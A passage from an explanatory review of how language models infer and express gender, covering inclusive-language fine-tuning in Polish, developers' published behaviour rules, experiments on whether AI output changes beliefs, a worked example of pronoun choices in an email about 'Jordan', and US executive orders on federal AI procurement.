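| Original | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
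| Original, with detailed guidelines in English | 1.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.7 | 65.1 | 68.7 |

Telling the model the rules helped much less than showing it examples. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which compares the model's words with the annotators' and can penalise valid alternatives they didn't choose. This favours the fine-tuned model, which had learned from the same annotators' habits. But the original model's recall was below 1%, so it made almost none of the changes the task required, and most of the improvement is probably real.

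The training weakens the masculine default and makes the two-gender assumption more explicit. Nearly 78% of the changes in the data name both a masculine and a feminine form, in full or in a shortened notation with a slash or an asterisk. German writers use a similar asterisk to include people of any gender, but Wróblewska and Żuk's scoring expands the Polish asterisk into one masculine and one feminine form. They left nonbinary forms for future work because Polish has no standard ones yet. A model trained this way would do well on a test of whether its output leaves out women, and that output would more often describe a group as men and women.

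### Developers' written rules

Some developers publish descriptions of the behaviour they are training for. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith call the document "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar purpose, but OpenAI cautions in it that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. Both documents are therefore evidence of what the companies want, but tests are still needed to find out what the models do.

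The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a fairness rule that neither users nor outside developers can override. Under this rule, the model must not discriminate on the basis of protected traits when helping with decisions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, then asks it to score the same proof by a student called Maria, and the model must give both a 5.

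The fairness rule requires equal treatment, which is also what OpenAI's study of names measured. A model that gave both students a 5 and wrote "his proof" for Mike and "her proof" for Maria would comply with the rule, even though it had inferred both students' genders from their names.

A more general instruction is more relevant to the Leslie note. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. The instruction is about what users want, not the gender of people they mention. Applied to Leslie, it would favour repeating the name or writing "they", since either works whatever Leslie's gender is and spares the user a question.

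## Effects on people and the dispute over what models should assume

Repeating Leslie's name instead of using a pronoun avoids a possible mistake about Leslie's gender. Critics of language models see a wider harm, because they expect people who keep reading "he" and "she" to conclude that there are only two genders.

### From Butler's theory to a testable claim

Hafner and colleagues base this argument on the work of Judith Butler. In their account, having a word for something makes it easier to imagine, so a language with words for only some experiences of gender limits what Butler calls the "imaginable domain". Norms that people often hear come to seem normal, and experiences that they seldom hear about can seem abnormal or even unimaginable. Models learn these norms from text and repeat them, so Hafner and colleagues argue that models might help keep them in place. They think these norms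 harm cisgender people too. For example, tying womanhood to the ability to become pregnant also excludes cisgender women who cannot.

Dev and colleagues hypothesize a cycle, which they did not test. Models learn from text that mostly leaves out nonbinary people, and readers treat the output as a "source of truth and scientific knowledge". Writers then stereotype nonbinary people or omit them from their own work, which later models learn from.

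The cycle requires models to increase people's exposure to text with only two genders. That exposure has to cause a lasting change in beliefs, and the change has to affect the text that later models learn from.

Studies of exposure mostly measure what models write, but a model's effect on exposure also depends on what people would have read otherwise. A rewrite that adds "she" to the Leslie note increases exposure, because the original had no pronoun. A model's story with a female nurse may not increase it, if a human author would also have made the nurse a woman. In the animal stories, models left gender out more often than people did, so replacing human authors with those models would reduce exposure to gendered characters.

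The link between reading such text and believing that there are only two genders is also less direct than it looks. Calling Leslie "she" describes one person and doesn't contradict the existence of nonbinary people. To conclude that everyone is a man or a woman, readers would have to be influenced by the absence of nonbinary people across many texts, which is harder to notice than a repeated stereotype.

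### Whether readers notice gender in generated text

People pick up gendered cues from a chatbot even when they know it is one. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) analysed 5,264 conversations between language models and 1,060 American adults, recruited in October 2026 to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers told participants that their partners were AI agents.

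For each chat, the researchers randomly chose one of seven instructions for the model, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). They also assigned a topic (commuting, relationships or sports) or left the topic open. Participants then rated their chat partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their rating.

Participants' average ratings followed the instructions but were less extreme. Feminine versions tended to write longer replies with "aww" and "sweetie", while the masculine versions' replies were shorter and more direct. Participants also relied on subject matter. One gave a "very feminine" partner a slightly masculine rating because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded the participant of a husband or brother. Others questioned their own reasoning, including a woman who had treated football as a masculine cue and then remembered watching a game the day before.

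When the researchers instructed the models to be neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly more masculine than the midpoint of 3. Women gave more masculine ratings than men at this level, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers could have compared the two groups at any of seven levels.

This experiment gives little evidence of how often people assign a gender to a chatbot unprompted, because the instructions told participants to assess one. The scale also ran from masculine to feminine, so its midpoint had to cover a partner with no gendered cues, one with a mixture and one who seemed nonbinary. A nonbinary participant objected to this, adding to one answer that it applied "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman". Only 19 participants identified as nonbinary, genderfluid or agender, too few for a separate analysis.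 Fadaei and colleagues did not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's beliefs about gender.

### Whether it changes what they believe

The best evidence that AI-generated material can change beliefs about gender comes from images. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed Americans six generated portraits of people in one job (accountant, mathematician or tailor). Participants saw either six men or three men and three women, then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Another 135 people gave estimates without seeing any portraits.

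Compared with that group, people who saw only men gave more biased estimates, and people who saw the mixed set gave less biased ones. Whether the researchers labelled the portraits as AI-generated or as an artist's work made no significant difference.

The random assignment makes this good evidence of a short-term effect. But participants gave their estimates straight after looking at the portraits, so the effect may have faded within minutes. They estimated how many accountants are men, and nobody asked them whether other genders exist. Both sets of portraits showed only men and women.

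A second experiment used text and did include a later survey. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had people each write seven short stories on a smartphone. Of the 414 participants they analysed, 340 saw up to three suggested next words, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. A language model produced the suggestions, and for each story the researchers instructed it either to follow stereotypes or to go against them. For a doctor, it might suggest "he" under the first instruction and "she" under the second.

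The table shows how many characters participants gave the stereotypical gender for every character they gave the other gender. In the wedding stories, the stereotypical choice was a partner of a different gender.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
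| Joe's partner | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotyped suggestions never changed the stories significantly, because people already wrote mostly male detectives and presidents without suggestions. Counter-stereotyped suggestions had a significant effect on every character except Joe's partner, but the stereotypical gender never became the less common one.

In the doctor stories, when the model suggested a confident woman, participants wrote significantly fewer confident doctors of unspecified gender. The suggestions had led some people to specify a gender they would otherwise have omitted. Baumler and Daumé did not test suggestions such as "they", so the experiment can't show whether neutral suggestions would have had the opposite effect.

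After the stories, participants took a one-minute break with a video of kittens. They then rated how warm, competent and conservative their ten closest friends thought straight and gay men and women were. Asking about friends was meant to make people more candid. People who had seen suggestions did not answer significantly differently from people who had not.

This is weak evidence that suggestions don't change beliefs. The comparison was exploratory, and the control group had only 74 people. Everyone in the other group received a random mix of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped suggestions, so any effects could have cancelled out. As with the portraits, none of the questions were about the number of genders.

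There is even less evidence on whether such effects last. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on bids for rental houses, in which explanations from a biased AI system made people's decisions more biased against Black hosts. The effect disappeared once the system stopped giving advice. Baumler and Daumé also cite research in which counter-stereotyped examples had only short-term effects on implicit bias. If attitudes are this hard to change, a chatbot may have trouble either strengthening or weakening the two-gender assumption. Years of daily use could still have lasting effects that a single session doesn't, but these experiments didn't test that.

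### Whether the cycle feeds itself

Model output could affect later models without changing anyone's mind, simply by ending up in their training text. Suppose people write a share h of their references to someone of unknown gender in neutral words, models write a share m that way, and models produce a fraction f of the new text. Then:

Neutral share in the new text = (1 − f) × h + f × m

The cycle occurs only if models exaggerate the proportions they learned. If they just reproduce them, m equals h and nothing changes. Suppose 20% of people's wording is neutral (h), models produce 30% of the text (f), and models use neutral wording half as often as the text they learned from. The neutral share falls to (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 17% in the first round and 16.6% in the second, then settles at about 16.5% because people keep writing neutral wording. In this example, a larger decline would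 require people to change how they write or models to produce a much larger fraction of the text.

By the same formula, models that use neutral wording more often than people do, as in the animal stories, would make neutral wording more common in later training text.

People also edit what models suggest. Women made up 26.3% of American detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested female detectives at that rate, only 17.7% of detectives in the finished stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time, because writers rejected female detectives more often than male ones.

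### Harm to the people described

Misgendering can hurt someone whether or not it changes what anyone else believes. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI, had them try three language tools and asked what could go wrong. For each tool, more than 84% of respondents could see or think of an undesirable outcome for nonbinary people. Respondents considered the potential harms of machine translation the most severe.

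Some of the harms respondents imagined were practical. A lease-signing system might fill in "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they", and an insurer's software might reject a claim because the diagnosis doesn't seem to match the patient's pronouns. Respondents also worried that grading software might mark singular "they" as an error.

The survey is useful as a list of risks, but it can't establish how common they are. Dev and colleagues asked respondents what could happen, which invites people to think of problems. They ran the survey mainly to test its design, and all but two respondents were white.

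Researchers cite earlier work on misgendering by computer vision and other interactive systems when discussing the effect on mental health. A correlation between misgendering and distress would not show how much of the distress misgendering causes, since people who are often misgendered may also face rejection or harassment. Findings about misgendering by relatives or colleagues may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot's mistake may matter less to someone than a parent's, but the chatbot may repeat it many times a day.

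### An email about Jordan

Suppose a manager gives a chatbot these notes for an email to a client: "Jordan finished the audit early. Jordan's slides are attached. Please thank Jordan on Monday." Jordan is a gender-neutral name, and the notes contain no other clue. The chatbot could handle this in four ways:

- It could guess the likelier gender: "Jordan finished the audit early, and his slides are attached. Please thank him on Monday."
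- It could use "they": "Jordan finished the audit early, and their slides are attached. Please thank them on Monday."
- It could avoid pronouns: "Thanks to Jordan, whose slides are attached, the audit finished early. Please pass on our thanks on Monday."
- It could ask the manager how the email should refer to Jordan.

The consequences depend on who Jordan is:

| Policy | A man who uses "he" | A woman who uses "she" | A nonbinary person who uses "they" |
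|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "he" | Correct | Misgendered; the client may expect a man | Misgendered; may have to correct the client or stay silent |
| Use "they" | Accurate if it means "unspecified", but the client may think he is nonbinary | The same risk, and the client doesn't learn that a woman did the work | Correct, though only by chance |
| Avoid pronouns | No error | No error, but the client may still picture a man | No error, but also no sign of the right pronoun |
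| Ask | Correct if the manager knows | Correct if the manager knows | Correct if the manager knows and Jordan uses "they" with clients |

In an invented example, 1,000 such emails are about different Jordans, of whom 700 are men, 290 are women and 10 are nonbinary people who use "they". A chatbot that always writes "he" misgenders 300 people, including all the women and all the nonbinary people. One that writes "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time spreads its errors more evenly but misgenders 423 people: 210 men, 203 women and all 10 nonbinary people. Always choosing the most likely gender produces the fewest errors of any guessing rule, but all of those errors affect people in the minority.

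If p is the probability that the guess is right, guessing is better than asking only when:

(1 − p) × cost of misgendering < cost of a question

For Jordan, p is 0.7, so asking is worthwhile if misgendering someone is more than 3.3 times as bad as bothering the manager with a question. For a name with a p of 0.99, misgendering would have to be more than 100 times as bad. A wrong guess also affects Jordan rather than the manager, who would only have had to answer a question.

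The right pronoun for a person can depend on the setting. Dev and colleagues point out that a nonbinary person may accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere. One of their respondents warned that models that connect information across contexts could reveal that someone is trans or nonbinary. If a chatbot learned Jordan's pronoun from a private message and used it in the client email, it would be accurate but could still do serious harm.

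Avoiding pronouns seems best for this email. It reads naturally, and the manager doesn't have to assume Jordan's gender or do any extra work. Asking makes more sense when the text can't easily stay neutral, as in a French translation or a two-page biography.

### What each side gets right

People who want wider gender categories have a strong case against guessing, since a chatbot that chooses only between "he" and "she" will misgender anyone who uses "they". Hafner and colleagues want models that don't equate gender with sex, represent terms such as "genderqueer" meaningfully, and don't stereotype the people these terms describe. Calling everyone "they" would not achieve these goals. Dev and colleagues reject a scheme of male, female and one neutral category because it treats all nonbinary people as if they had the same gender. They also doubt that models should divide gender into fixed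 categories at all.

Someone who holds that sex or gender is binary can reply that nearly every Jordan is a man or a woman, and that "they" for one known person sounds unnatural or endorses a theory they reject. But limiting the possible answers to two doesn't establish which one is true of Jordan. A person with this view has as much reason as anyone to object when a chatbot calls a woman named Jordan "he".

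The wording of a question can also carry assumptions about gender. "Is Jordan a man or a woman?" assumes that there are two possibilities, while "What are Jordan's pronouns?" suggests that pronouns are a matter of personal choice. "How should the email refer to Jordan?" assumes neither.

Defenders of statistical inference have a stronger case with names that belong mostly to one gender. If 99% of the people with a certain name are women, a chatbot that refuses to write "she" will annoy many users to prevent few mistakes. People make the same inference when they read the name. The earlier objection to names as proxies still applies, because a low error rate doesn't help the person whom the software gets wrong. The defence is also weaker for an email than for a study of a million dead authors, because the chatbot can ask the manager, who probably knows Jordan.

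The worry that neutral wording hides women has better experimental support than the reinforcement argument. In Gardner and Brown-Schmidt's experiments, people who saw only a character's last name mostly remembered a man. A client who reads a neutral email about Jordan may also remember Jordan as a man. AlDahoul and colleagues' mixed portraits reduced bias by showing women in the job, which neutral wording can't do.

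Making women visible is a good reason to include them when a model invents people, as in a story about an accountant. It doesn't justify calling a real person named Jordan "she" without knowing Jordan's gender. It also doesn't require a model to treat men and women as the only possibilities, since a story can include a nonbinary accountant too.

### The two executive orders

The American government has taken a side in part of this dispute. Executive Order 14168, issued in January 2025, recognises two unchangeable sexes. It directs federal agencies and has no rule for chatbots, but an agency that follows it would presumably not want its software to ask for people's pronouns. The White House was still presenting two genders as official policy in November 2026.

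President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts output, and its definition of DEI includes "transgenderism" and the manipulation of "sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples is a model response telling a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

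Neither principle mentions pronouns. Under the first, models must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This applies to requests for facts or analysis, which may not include polishing an email, but the same reasoning would count against guessing Jordan's gender. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An official could consider a default "they" such a judgment, although the order doesn't say so. A manager who tells the chatbot that Jordan uses "they" has prompted the word, so the chatbot should be allowed to use it. Repeating Jordan's name is the safest default under both principles.

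In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) told agencies on December 11, 2025 how to carry out the order. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vought's version of the neutrality principle drops the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". National security systems are exempt, though he encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

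Agencies were still putting the order into effect in autumn 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) had issued guidance on its own contracts in May. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Their concerns included the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause about a week before October 6 (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The Pentagon then issued guidance for its own buyers, as reported on October 23 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

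Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must request at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased output. They may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests if they think they need more information. An agency can therefore meet the requirements and buy a chatbot without seeing any test results on how it infers gender.
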